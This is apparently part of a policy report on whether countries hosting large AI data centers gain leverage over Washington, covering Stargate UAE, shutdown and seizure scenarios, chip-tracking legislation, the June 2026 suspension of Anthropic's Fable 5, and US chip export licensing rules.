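Where plans are marked "not established", the operator may well have described them somewhere. The Malaysian figure comes from an earlier edition of Epoch AI's *Data centers*, and the Saudi one from the newspaper *Al Eqtisadiah* (2026), which reports that the state-backed company Humain says it is on schedule despite the war with Iran. Large sites may also be missing, since Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the database covers 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent.

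The evidence is best for Abilene. OpenAI's *Stargate advances with partnership with Oracle* described early training and inference there in July 2025, and the announcement about GPT-5.5 followed nine months later. A lab can evidently use one site for both training and inference.

OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* says the site could provide compute within a 2,000-mile radius that contains up to half the world's population. *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), on the UAE president's official website, mohamedbinzayed.ae, refers to "regional compute resources" from the wider campus. Converge Digest's *Stargate UAE G42 and OpenAI plan 1 GW cluster in Abu Dhabi* lists fast inference first among the cluster's purposes, followed by scientific discovery and innovation in sectors such as energy.

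In Computer Weekly's *AI’s next compute layer is likely to come from outside Silicon Valley*, Ilman Shazhaev, the head of an Abu Dhabi AI company, writes that G42's subsidiary Core42 already rents out inference capacity from the city. He expects training of large models to stay in the biggest hyperscale facilities for now, while inference spreads to places such as Mumbai, Nairobi and São Paulo. He has a business interest in the second prediction, but less obviously in the first.

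None of this rules out training in Abu Dhabi. Nvidia is due to supply Stargate UAE with GB300 systems, a newer version of the GB200 systems at Abilene. These chips can train models, so the workload depends on what OpenAI chooses and what the two governments allow. OpenAI could also change its mind after the site opens.

Stargate UAE may be too small for the very largest training runs. The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If that trend continues, the largest site in early 2028 will have about four times the current capacity of Colossus 2, which already uses more power than the 1 gigawatt planned for Stargate UAE. Labs could still train very good models there, but a lab that wanted the largest possible run on one site would go elsewhere.

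It is less clear whether the other hosts will get frontier training or only inference. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists three Indian projects, one of 3 gigawatts and two of 1 gigawatt each, and estimates that Norway will have 9 percent of Europe's AI compute in 2031. These figures don't show how the chips will be used.

India has local training capacity. Shazhaev reports that the Indian company Yotta supplies over half the compute for a government program to build Indian foundation models, and that its cloud also runs a public translation service in 11 languages. This capacity may be valuable to India, but it gives the country no leverage over American labs because none of them depend on it.

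### Is inference overtaking training?

If most AI compute goes to inference, hosts that attract only inference will have a larger market. Brookings summarizes the disagreement over whether this is happening. The International Energy Agency wrote in 2026 that AI's energy use had "shifted decisively from training to inference", because reasoning models and agents need more computation for each task. In December 2025 the consulting firm McKinsey projected that inference would use more energy than training from 2027. But the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI found in August 2025 that the trend was unclear, and noted that more demand for AI could also encourage labs to train larger models.

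Even McKinsey's date isn't entirely settled. Shazhaev cites the firm for a forecast that inference will overtake training in AI data centers by 2030.

Some of the disagreement is probably about what to count. Reinforcement learning generates its rollouts with the same kind of computation as inference, but for training, so an estimate based on electricity use can't easily separate the two. The world total also includes a lot of compute outside the frontier labs. Inference could therefore dominate worldwide even if a frontier lab spends half its compute on research and training, as OpenAI did in 2025. OpenAI's research share was higher in 2024.

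OpenAI's figures suggest a shift towards inference, but two years of data from one company are weak evidence. Growth in inference also won't necessarily benefit overseas hosts. The United States has most of the world's AI compute, and the short delay over fiber is not a major obstacle to serving foreign customers from Texas.

### What a host could interrupt

A host that shuts down customer inference causes trouble within seconds, but an operator with free chips elsewhere can redirect the requests.

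Moving a whole cloud service can be harder than redirecting questions to a chatbot, because its sites often hold customers' own data and software. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centers in the Emirates and one in Bahrain in March 2026, and The Straits Times reported in September that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted. A host could therefore do lasting damage to customers who have built their systems around a local site.

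Many of those customers would be the UAE's own citizens. Larry Ellison, the chairman of Oracle, says the finished Stargate UAE will have enough capacity to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. If they come to rely on the site, Abu Dhabi can't shut it down without hurting its own ministries and banks, which makes a threat to do so less credible.

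Stopping a training run doesn't affect customers straight away and usually destroys little work. Labs have to save copies of a model during training because chips fail often. If each chip fails once a year on average, as Google's simulations assume, a cluster of 150,000 chips has a failure about every three and a half minutes. A lab with a recent copy stored outside the country can resume from there once it has another cluster.

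The wait for that cluster could hurt the lab in a close race. Suppose a host stops a 100-day run on day 20, and the lab can find only a cluster half as large. The remaining 80 days of work would take 160, so the model would be 80 days late. If the host waits until day 90, the remaining 10 days of work would take 20, so the model would be only 10 days late. The later the host stops the run, the less it delays the model, even though the lab has spent more on the run by then.

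A lab could shorten the delay by taking chips from its experiments, at the price of slower research.

Hosting experiments and rollouts probably gives a country the least power to threaten a sudden loss, because the lab can choose which experiments to drop and can send the rollouts to other sites. Losing a large cluster used for this work would slow the lab's progress over months, but it wouldn't cause a public outage that would force a quick settlement.

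Brookings sees particular risks at sites that develop frontier models, including those that run inference for research, because theft or sabotage there could quickly become a strategic disadvantage. Washington therefore has good reason to attach its strictest licence conditions to the sites that hosts most want.

Spreading training across countries increases the risk of model theft. With Google's method, every site holds a full copy of the model, and sites that generate rollouts also need the latest version. A lab that divides its work among eight hosts is less vulnerable to any one of them cutting the power, but it has to protect the model in eight places.

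## If a host and Washington fall out, who can switch the cluster off?

Either side can switch the cluster off. The host can stop it in minutes by cutting its electricity. The company that runs the models can withdraw them within hours, and the US government can order the company to do so, as it did in June 2026. To judge the hostage claim, it helps to consider what losses each side's moves would cause, both immediately and a couple of years later.

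### What a host can do

The host's mildest option is an inspection. Officials can cite a fire-safety or data-protection complaint and ask to see the machines. This takes almost no effort, and while they might learn something about the site, they would certainly worry the operator. But a lab that suspects inspectors of trying to copy its newest model can stop sending new models there, which would make the site less valuable.

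A host could also refuse visas to foreign engineers or bar them from the site. The cluster would keep running, because operators manage most of it over the network, but someone has to replace broken parts on site. Local technicians can do some of that work. The pressure would build over weeks, and the host could end it at any time, so this would suit a tax dispute better than an emergency.

If the host suspects the operator is about to leave, it can ban equipment exports. This would keep the chips in the country, but they lose value every month, so the host would gain most in the ban's first year.

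Cutting the power does the most damage in a short time. Based on Phillips-Robins and colleagues' revenue estimate, a full 1-gigawatt site would lose about $460 million a week. The host could blame the grid and restore the supply the next day. But a power cut would give the host no computing time, and it would cut off the host's own users too.

Seizing the site would give the host the machines as well. That would add little at Stargate UAE, because G42, an Emirati company, will probably own the chips anyway.

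### How long seized chips would stay useful

Seized chips wouldn't stop working just because Nvidia stopped helping. The company's basic drivers are free to download, and engineers with physical access can usually wipe a server and install their own software. The black market is good evidence that chips are useful without official support, since buyers of smuggled chips are unlikely to get help from Nvidia. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on December 3 that he believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

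A shortage of spare parts would shrink the cluster gradually. Engineers could strip broken servers to repair others, but they couldn't make new chips. If a tenth of the working chips failed permanently each year, 81 percent would still work after two years. Without software updates, security holes would stay open and some newer models might be hard to run.

Missing out on new generations of chips would be a much bigger problem. If the world's stock of compute kept tripling every year, the cluster's share would fall by almost 90% in two years, even if every chip still worked.

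Leicht acknowledges that chips wear out and that their owners need newer ones, but he points out that a few years are a long time when nobody can stockpile AI output. He also thinks that a country with a lot of compute could use it to get better terms on its next purchase. That seems plausible for a host in good standing, but not for one that has just seized foreign-owned machines.

A host that lost access to American models could still load Chinese ones onto the seized chips and keep many of its public services going. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, and that these rival models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

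### Could the host get the model weights?

An operator can encrypt a model's stored weights and keep the keys in another country. The chips need a readable copy in memory while they run the model, but that copy disappears when the power goes off. A host that cuts the electricity would then be left with files it has no practical way to read, so it would be hard for the host to both shut down the cluster and steal the model.

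To capture the weights during a seizure, the host would have to keep the machines running, cut their outside connections before the operator could send a command to erase the model, and read the weights from memory. The operator can guard against this by setting the machines to erase their encryption keys when they lose contact with headquarters. Recent Nvidia data center chips also have a mode meant to stop a machine's owner from reading the data on it. It is uncertain how well that mode would resist a government with full control of the building and plenty of time.

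Stealing the weights before any open dispute would probably be easier. At one byte per parameter, a model with 2 trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes and fits on a single portable drive. An employee who helped the host while relations were still good could be more useful than soldiers at the site.

Stealing the weights also gives a host a different kind of leverage from cutting the power. The lab keeps its own copy and can go on serving customers, so the host can only threaten to use the model, publish it or give it to a rival. That threat weakens with each new model the lab releases.

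### What if the host gave the chips to China?

The most worrying possibility for Washington, which Leicht raises, is that a host changes sides during a US–China crisis. Without shipping anything, the host could let Chinese engineers use the cluster over ordinary fiber connections or invite them to the site.

The effect would depend on when this happened. China has about 10 percent of the world's AI compute, and that share would be about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. The 253,000 that Epoch AI projects for Stargate UAE in December would add about 4 percent to that. Leicht's 2 million would add a third, but Stargate UAE isn't due to have that many until January 2028.

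By then the world may have about 165 million H100-equivalents. If the American and Chinese shares stayed the same, the United States would have about 7.2 times as much compute on its territory as China. Adding 2 million to China's total would cut that ratio to about 6.4. A Chinese lab might value the cluster more than these figures suggest, because it would get many advanced chips in one place and China relies more on weaker ones. Still, the chips would matter mainly if the crisis reached its peak within months.

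Leicht's argument is therefore strongest for a very large host in a short crisis, and is weak for a country like Norway or India in an ordinary trade dispute.

### What Washington and the operator can already do

The US government can block new and replacement chips by refusing export licences, and Nvidia and server makers can end technical support. Neither step would turn off a running cluster, but the host would notice the loss when it tried to expand or repair the site.

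The operator and its tenant can act much faster. If an American company runs the machines, its staff can normally log in from headquarters and shut them down without any special feature in the chips. A lab can delete its models from the site, withdraw the keys and close customers' accounts. These methods work only while the company is still connected to the site and the host hasn't replaced the company's software, so a host planning a seizure would try to cut off headquarters first.

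Washington can reach the operator through its American parent company. A local manager may face arrest for obeying an American order, but headquarters can close accounts and withdraw models without the manager's help. The Treasury can also put a foreign company or official on its sanctions list, which generally prohibits American companies from doing business with them.

Export controls can apply to models as well as chips. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the June order as the first known use of these powers on a particular frontier model. The law firm warns that companies may have to block both direct logins and API calls (automated requests from one program to another). A host's ministry could therefore lose a model it uses only through another company's software.

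### Chip tracking and remote shutdown

A switch built into the chip would be more powerful, because it might still work after a host had seized the site and replaced its software. Nvidia opposes such a switch, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes the company's position as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

Nvidia does accept some tracking. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers. A year later it said it would require non-US "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in AI chips, to use it. According to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), the tool verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products for audits by BIS.

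This requirement is Nvidia's own policy, but Congress may soon add a legal one. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require checks on whether exported advanced chips have ended up in prohibited places. On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the sponsors needed. As of December 4, the measure was not yet law and Congress had not released the final text.

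Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a version to the House in June that shows what the act might require. Commerce would have a year to bring in the checks, and could choose from several methods:

- Inspectors could visit the site and count the chips.
- An American company that keeps continuous control of the chips could certify that they are all there.
- A trusted server could send the chip a signal and time the reply.

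The last method relies on the speed of light in fiber. A reply within 2 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 200 kilometers from the server. Network delays can make the chip look farther away than it is, but not closer.

Whether this is practical is disputed. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, who cosponsors the act, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to a request for confirmation.

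Tracking is meant to catch smugglers, and this limit matters more for the hostage claim. If the Emirati government took over a data center in Abu Dhabi but left the chips in place, they could still pass a location check. An inspection or a company's certificate would reveal the change of control, but Washington would hardly need either to learn of an open seizure.

The act's supporters and critics also disagree about a kill switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the act, says it explicitly forbids one. That seems too strong for Huizenga's version, which only bars reading the act as directing Commerce to require a mechanism "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. The clause doesn't plainly stop Commerce from seeking either feature under other powers, and a separate clause leaves the department's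 other enforcement powers unchanged.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a critic of the Chip Security Act, argues that the bill would have officials consider further mechanisms that could slow or disable a chip. Huizenga's version would give the Commerce Department two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) found the same timetable in the version that a House committee passed in March and criticized it as far too slow. If Congress passes the act this month on those terms, the stronger requirements might not arrive until the end of 2030.

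### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The June 2026 order is the best test so far of how quickly Washington can cut off foreign users. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had given only to a limited group of organisations, but with added safeguards against misuse, including hacking.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received a government directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

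Anthropic had no practical way to block only foreigners, so it disabled both models for every customer. Its other models stayed available. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, describes a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute that evening. The model stopped answering at 9:59 p.m., just over four and a half hours after the order arrived.

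Anthropic complied but disagreed with the decision. It had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, known software flaws, and it said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. It argued that recalling every model with such a narrow jailbreak would stop almost all new releases. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process set out in law.

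Some observers doubted that security was the only motive. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) recounts that in February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for all lawful purposes. Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous its models could be. The effect on foreign customers was the same either way. Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026) points out that a political dispute inside the United States is enough to cut off British users, even if Washington has no quarrel with Britain.

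Allied politicians reacted quickly, and Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* collects several reactions. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said nobody had done anything wrong but that Canada would be mistaken not to "build out and diversify". Christophe Grudler, a French member of the European Parliament, said the United States had a "kill-switch" over essential technologies and was willing to use it. Al Carns, a former British armed forces minister, complained that British hospitals had been piloting the model and called for Britain to develop its own. Emmanuel Macron promoted a joint French and Indian effort.

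France also cited the episode when it announced that it would replace the American data company Palantir with a domestic supplier.

Access came back in stages. About two weeks after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 worldwide the next day. The trade publication MeriTalk reports that the company had agreed to strengthen its cybersecurity safeguards and work more closely with the government. Axios noted that it remained unclear what Anthropic had changed to address the concern about foreign nationals.

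The government sometimes needed only to ask. In the same period, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved customers at officials' request.

### Did the location of the servers matter?

Where the servers were located did not affect who lost access. A French company would have lost access to Fable 5 whether servers in Paris or Virginia handled its requests.

Cooperating with the US government's tests didn't earn an exemption either. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, but British users lost access with the rest.

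If OpenAI received a similar order about a model running at Stargate UAE, it would have to withdraw the model, but G42 would still have the chips and might run an open-weight model instead. Local compute can give a host this fallback if the host controls the machines and Washington hasn't also restricted their use. The host would still have to negotiate access to the best American models.

The case also doesn't show how Washington would treat a particular host. The order affected hundreds of millions of people, including Americans, and lasted only 18 days. An order aimed at one government's accounts would be easier for a company to carry out and would upset far fewer customers at home. But a host with a large cluster might have influential supporters in the United States. During the June dispute, the heads of companies such as Nvidia and Adobe lobbied the administration to restore access,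 and an operator with billions of dollars invested in the host country would have even more reason to lobby.

### Who loses more?

Suppose a dispute over a finished 1-gigawatt site escalates one step at a time. The table gives a rough judgement of who loses more at each step if nobody backs down.

| Move | First week | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| The host cuts the power | The operator: about $460 million in revenue | The host: an idle site and few new investors |
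| Washington stops new chips | Neither loses much | The host: most of its share of world compute |
| The lab withdraws its models and closes accounts | The host: its ministries and companies lose services | Probably the host, but less if it has moved to other models |
| The host seizes the chips | The tenant, and the chip owner if it is foreign | The host: no replacements and ageing machines |
| The host lets China use the chips | The United States, if the crisis is urgent | The host, unless China keeps supplying it |

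The host does most of its damage early, before the operator has found other chips, so the host needs a quick settlement. The operator may well wait, especially if it has another site about to open, and the host can't make the wait harder on the operator without hurting itself further.

Washington can hurt a host the same day by withdrawing American models, whereas stopping chip exports may take a year or more to have an effect. A host that has moved its public services onto those models is vulnerable to a withdrawal even if it controls the cluster's power supply. It would be less vulnerable if it had already tested another model on chips it owned, though American officials might take those preparations as a sign of what it was planning.

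Washington's moves can also weaken its leverage after the dispute ends. Alex Stamos, the security chief at the software company Corridor, said in June that American companies were rushing to sign backup contracts for open-weight models from non-US suppliers. If foreign governments do the same, later threats to withdraw a model will worry them less. Backup contracts wouldn't get them new Nvidia chips, so the United States would keep the long-term advantage until a host had another good chip supplier.

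A host that has already decided to break with the United States is harder to deter because it no longer expects more American chips, so threatening to withhold them won't work.

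## How do US export rules sort host countries, and what do licences demand?

The US licensing system lets Washington refuse new chips to a host country. Long before any dispute, it also affects how many chips a country can get and which companies may own them. The system sorts countries mainly by the risk that chips will end up serving China, and does not formally consider how much compute a country already hosts.

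### One order, from purchase to installation

Suppose a Malaysian company orders servers with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips for a data center in Malaysia. The chips are made in Taiwan and may never enter the United States, but US export rules still cover them because the factory makes them with American technology. This is known as the foreign direct product rule.

The seller first classifies the goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations it can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (BIS, 2025) gives the main threshold as 4,800, or 1,600 for a chip that packs enough performance into a small area. An H100 scores about 15,800, so it falls into the most tightly controlled class, 3A090.a. A server full of H100s falls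 into the matching class for computers.

The seller then looks up the destination. BIS puts close partners in groups A:5 and A:6. Three of its D groups matter for chips. D:1 covers countries that raise national security concerns, D:4 covers those that raise missile technology concerns, and D:5 covers those under a US arms embargo, including China. In October 2023, BIS extended its chip controls to all three groups, which brought in Saudi Arabia and the UAE because they were in D:4. Malaysia is in none of the three, but BIS has required a licence for sales there too since November 19, 2026.

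The licence requirement also depends on the buyer and the users. If the buyer has a Chinese parent company, the seller needs a licence wherever the data center is. If the buyer is American, the new Malaysian requirement generally does not apply and the seller only has to report the sale. The company in the example fits neither case, so the seller needs a licence unless the sale qualifies for a licence exception, a standing permission for sales that meet certain conditions.

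The seller applies to BIS, which can consult the Departments of State, Defense and Energy before it approves the sale, refuses it or approves it with conditions. After approval, the seller records the shipment in the government's electronic export system and keeps its own records for five years.

US export rules still apply to servers after they are installed in Malaysia, even if a Malaysian company owns them. The owner may need new US permission to sell them to another Malaysian company, move them to Indonesia or rent a large part of them to a Chinese tenant.

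### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

In its last days, the Biden administration tried to set up one licensing system for the whole world. The *Framework*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to export the most powerful chips to any country, but it sorted countries into three tiers and eased the requirement for some of them.

The top tier had 18 partners of the United States, including Britain, Japan, Norway, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies there could buy chips without a licence if they first certified that they would follow certain conditions. Buyers had to be headquartered in a top-tier country as well as located in one, so a Saudi-owned data center in Norway would not have qualified. The bottom tier was China, the other D:5 countries and Macau, where the existing strict controls remained.

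All other countries were in the middle group, including India, Malaysia, Poland, Switzerland and the Gulf states. BIS gave these countries several ways to get the chips, each with its own limit. The last column converts the limits into H100 equivalents, at 15,800 TPP per H100.

| Route | Limit in TPP | Roughly, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences, whole country, 2025–2027 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 |
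| The same, if the government gave security assurances | Up to 1,580,000,000 | 100,000 |
| One approved national operator, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| One approved national operator, late 2026 | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
| One approved national operator, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

Each operator had a separate quota for each country, and these quotas didn't count against the country's cap. A country with several approved operators could therefore have hosted well over 50,000 chips. BIS set the quotas to keep each operator about 12 months behind the cluster size that BIS expected the most advanced models to need.

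These limits would have constrained the UAE only later. If approved, G42 could have installed chips equivalent to about 270,000 H100s by the end of 2026, slightly more than Epoch AI projects for Stargate UAE this December. But the full one-gigawatt site would hold about 2 million H100-equivalents, more than six times the 2027 quota. The full site is due in 2028, for which BIS had not yet set quotas.

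Companies based in the United States or another top-tier country could apply for a separate, worldwide approval. With it they could build in any country outside the bottom tier, within three limits:

- At most 25 percent of a company's AI computing power could be outside the top tier.
- At most 7 percent could be in any single country outside the top tier.
- An American company had to keep at least half at home.

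Under these limits, a host could still have reached a large share of the world's AI compute, but mostly with chips that American companies owned. Five American companies own about 71 percent of the world's AI compute. If each had put the full 7 percent of its compute into the same middle-tier country, that country would have had about 5 percent of the world total, which is Leicht's benchmark for an "AI oil state". The 7 percent limit didn't apply in Norway or Japan.

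The rule also required companies to get a licence before sending abroad the weights of an unpublished model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless the model was weaker than the best one anyone could download. BIS exempted transfers to companies from top-tier countries if the receiving site met BIS's security requirements. The rule added no restrictions on using models through apps and APIs, the kind of access that the June 2026 order against Anthropic cut off.

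### Enforcement stopped before it started

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce it. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes the bureau calling the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promising a much simpler one.

Allies may have helped bring this about. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports protests from industry and US partners. But the Trump administration already wanted to sell more American AI abroad, so it's hard to say how much the partners' protests mattered. At most, the episode suggests hosts can influence Washington when they want the same thing as American chip companies.

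The promised replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule didn't arrive. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the administration was still working on it, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senators Call for Keeping Certain Parts of AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). That month, Senators Warren and Rounds (2025), from opposite parties, asked the administration to keep the incentives for companies to hold most of their compute in the United States. They worried that foreign governments' "generous subsidies" would draw that compute abroad. So a host's success in attracting American data centers can create pressure in Congress for tighter limits.

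On February 26, 2026, the Commerce Department sent a draft rule on worldwide chip exports to the White House office that reviews regulations. It withdrew the draft about two weeks later, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *US Commerce Department Withdraws AI Chip Export Rule* (2026), which summarizes Reuters reporting. Some reports said drafts from this period would have made large exports depend on assurances from the buyer's government or on investment in the United States, but those terms remain unconfirmed.

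Government assurances would not have been new, since the Diffusion Rule had already offered to double a country's cap in return for them. An investment condition would have been a bigger change, and the UAE could meet it far more easily than Kenya.

The Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations even after BIS announced that it would stop enforcing it. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that this announcement was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The act requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress, and BIS had not submitted the announcement.

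The announcement also left sellers unsure which older requirements still applied. Since November 2023, they had needed a licence to supply any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, even if the chips were going to Singapore or the UAE. The Diffusion Rule moved that requirement for the strongest chips into the section that BIS later said it would largely not enforce (Wise, 2026, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities*). BIS did not say until May 31, 2026 that the 2023 requirement had been in force all along.

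A company that misread the announcement could thus have broken the law for a year. BIS allowed "bona fide operators" of data centers to keep using their existing chips until further notice but didn't define the term, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out.

### Who needs a licence now

On November 19, 2026, BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. It restored the earlier licence requirement for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. It also added Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where it saw a risk that buyers would divert chips.

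The table shows how these rules apply to chips in the strongest class. It assumes that the buyer has no Chinese parent company unless stated otherwise, and that the site won't supply much computing power to Chinese companies.

| Buyer and place | Planned in January 2025 | Since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Norwegian company in Norway | No licence, but conditions | No licence |
| Indian company in India | Capped | No licence |
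| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Capped | Licence |
| American company in Malaysia | 7 percent limit, with worldwide approval | No licence, but the seller reports the sale |
| Local company in a D:1 or D:4 country | Capped | Licence, unless the country is also in A:5 or A:6 |
| Chinese-owned company in any of these places | Licence, normally refused | Licence |

The UAE has its own arrangement. In July 2026, BIS moved it to A:5 but kept the chip licence requirement for everyone except the Emirati government and approved companies, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*.

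Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) reports that since January 2026, BIS has considered case by case even sales to China of certain chips, such as Nvidia's H200. Before that, BIS presumed that it would refuse them.

Malaysia is a difficult case for the indispensability claim. The new requirement applied to the country even though a large site was already running at Nusajaya, and the traffic in chips may well have drawn Washington's attention.

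The same rule can also be read as helping hosts, because BIS left American companies free to keep expanding in Malaysia and so largely protected the part of its industry that those companies depend on. That protection is tied to American ownership, however. If the Malaysian government wants chips that a Malaysian company controls, it needs Washington's approval for each sale, while Microsoft generally doesn't. The exemption therefore pushes the five countries towards hosting more compute and owning less of it.

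Congress may soon put more of the system into law, which a later administration couldn't undo with a press release. It could start with the Chip Security Act and the two other chip measures proposed for the annual defense bill. Chip controls have strong support in the House. Its Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would codify existing restrictions on selling the most advanced chips, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* (2026). The full House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which deals with renting chips through the cloud, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026).

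### Renting computing power to Chinese companies

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that it could not buy. BIS had concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

Under the new rule, a seller needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in D:5 countries or Macau, or to their subsidiaries. That is about 760 H100s, a tiny share of the chips at a modern site. The requirement applies worldwide, so it covers Norway and Japan as well as Malaysia.

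Operators can't easily avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work among several sites, because BIS adds up data centers that are networked to work as one. The rule also covers a site that takes on a large Chinese customer years after the chips arrive. Data centers that were already serving such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or face restrictions on future exports.

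Hosts may already be losing business as a result. The research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud deals that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule came out, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The firm thinks Chinese labs may train more of their models at home and use foreign sites for inference.

Losing these customers also weakens hosts' bargaining position. A host can be tougher with an American tenant if Chinese companies are waiting to rent its data centers, but a large Chinese tenant now needs US government approval if the site uses controlled chips.

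### What operators have to promise

BIS can attach conditions to any licence, but companies rarely publish them. The bureau's rules and approval programs are a good guide to what it requires, though some of the conditions below come from the Diffusion Rule and no longer apply in that form.

**Security.** In October 2024, BIS began allowing data centers to be approved in advance. American sellers could then ship to an approved operator without applying for a licence each time, but the operator had to meet high standards of physical and computer security, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* explains. The Diffusion Rule required both companies to get approval if one owned the chips and the other ran them, which could have applied to G42 and its American partners at Stargate UAE.

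**Customer checks.** An operator must find out who its customers are and who owns them. Buyers in the Diffusion Rule's top tier also had to promise not to rent companies from outside that tier enough computing power to train a model above the 10²⁶ threshold, unless BIS agreed. For sales to China, the January 2026 rule requires customer checks and safeguards on remote access.

Under the Diffusion Rule, a company with worldwide approval had to tell BIS about a new data center 180 days before any chips went there. Today, sellers have to report chips they send without a licence to American companies in the five newly controlled countries.

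**Resale and relocation.** The owner usually can't pass controlled chips on to a buyer or country that would itself need a licence.

**Chinese links.** Operators applying for national approval under the Diffusion Rule had to describe their business and corporate ties to government and military bodies in D:5 countries. BIS can also limit Chinese equipment or staff in individual cases. Operators already have a reason to be careful about staff, because under US law sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee can count as an export to that person's country.

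The January 2026 rule for China requires the seller to certify that there is enough supply for buyers in the United States. If BIS applied the same test to other countries during a chip shortage, hosts would have to wait behind American customers even if they had kept their promises.

BIS has few people to check all this. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the bureau's enforcement unit had 299 positions and 25 officials stationed overseas, and that staff had more cases and leads than they could handle (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). He asked for 669 positions and 65 overseas officials. BIS therefore has to rely heavily on what sellers and operators report about themselves.

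A host could offer to help with that by sharing customs records, letting American officials visit sites and prosecuting smugglers. BIS can't do this work alone, so the help might earn the host faster licences. But any careful government could make the same offer, even without a large cluster.

### What changing rules do to a host's bargaining position

In 22 months, US export rules for Malaysia went from a planned cap to no general licence requirement, and then to a licence requirement for Malaysian companies. A data center is meant to last much longer. Phillips-Robins and colleagues model a site that runs for twelve years and needs three sets of chips.

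If a host has the first set and an 80 percent chance of permission for each of the next two, and one refusal ends the project, it can expect 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 = 2.44 sets, nearly a fifth less than three. With a 50 percent chance each time, it can expect only 1.75. Investors will value the site based on that expected number, and the host will have to satisfy Washington every four years to protect what it has built.

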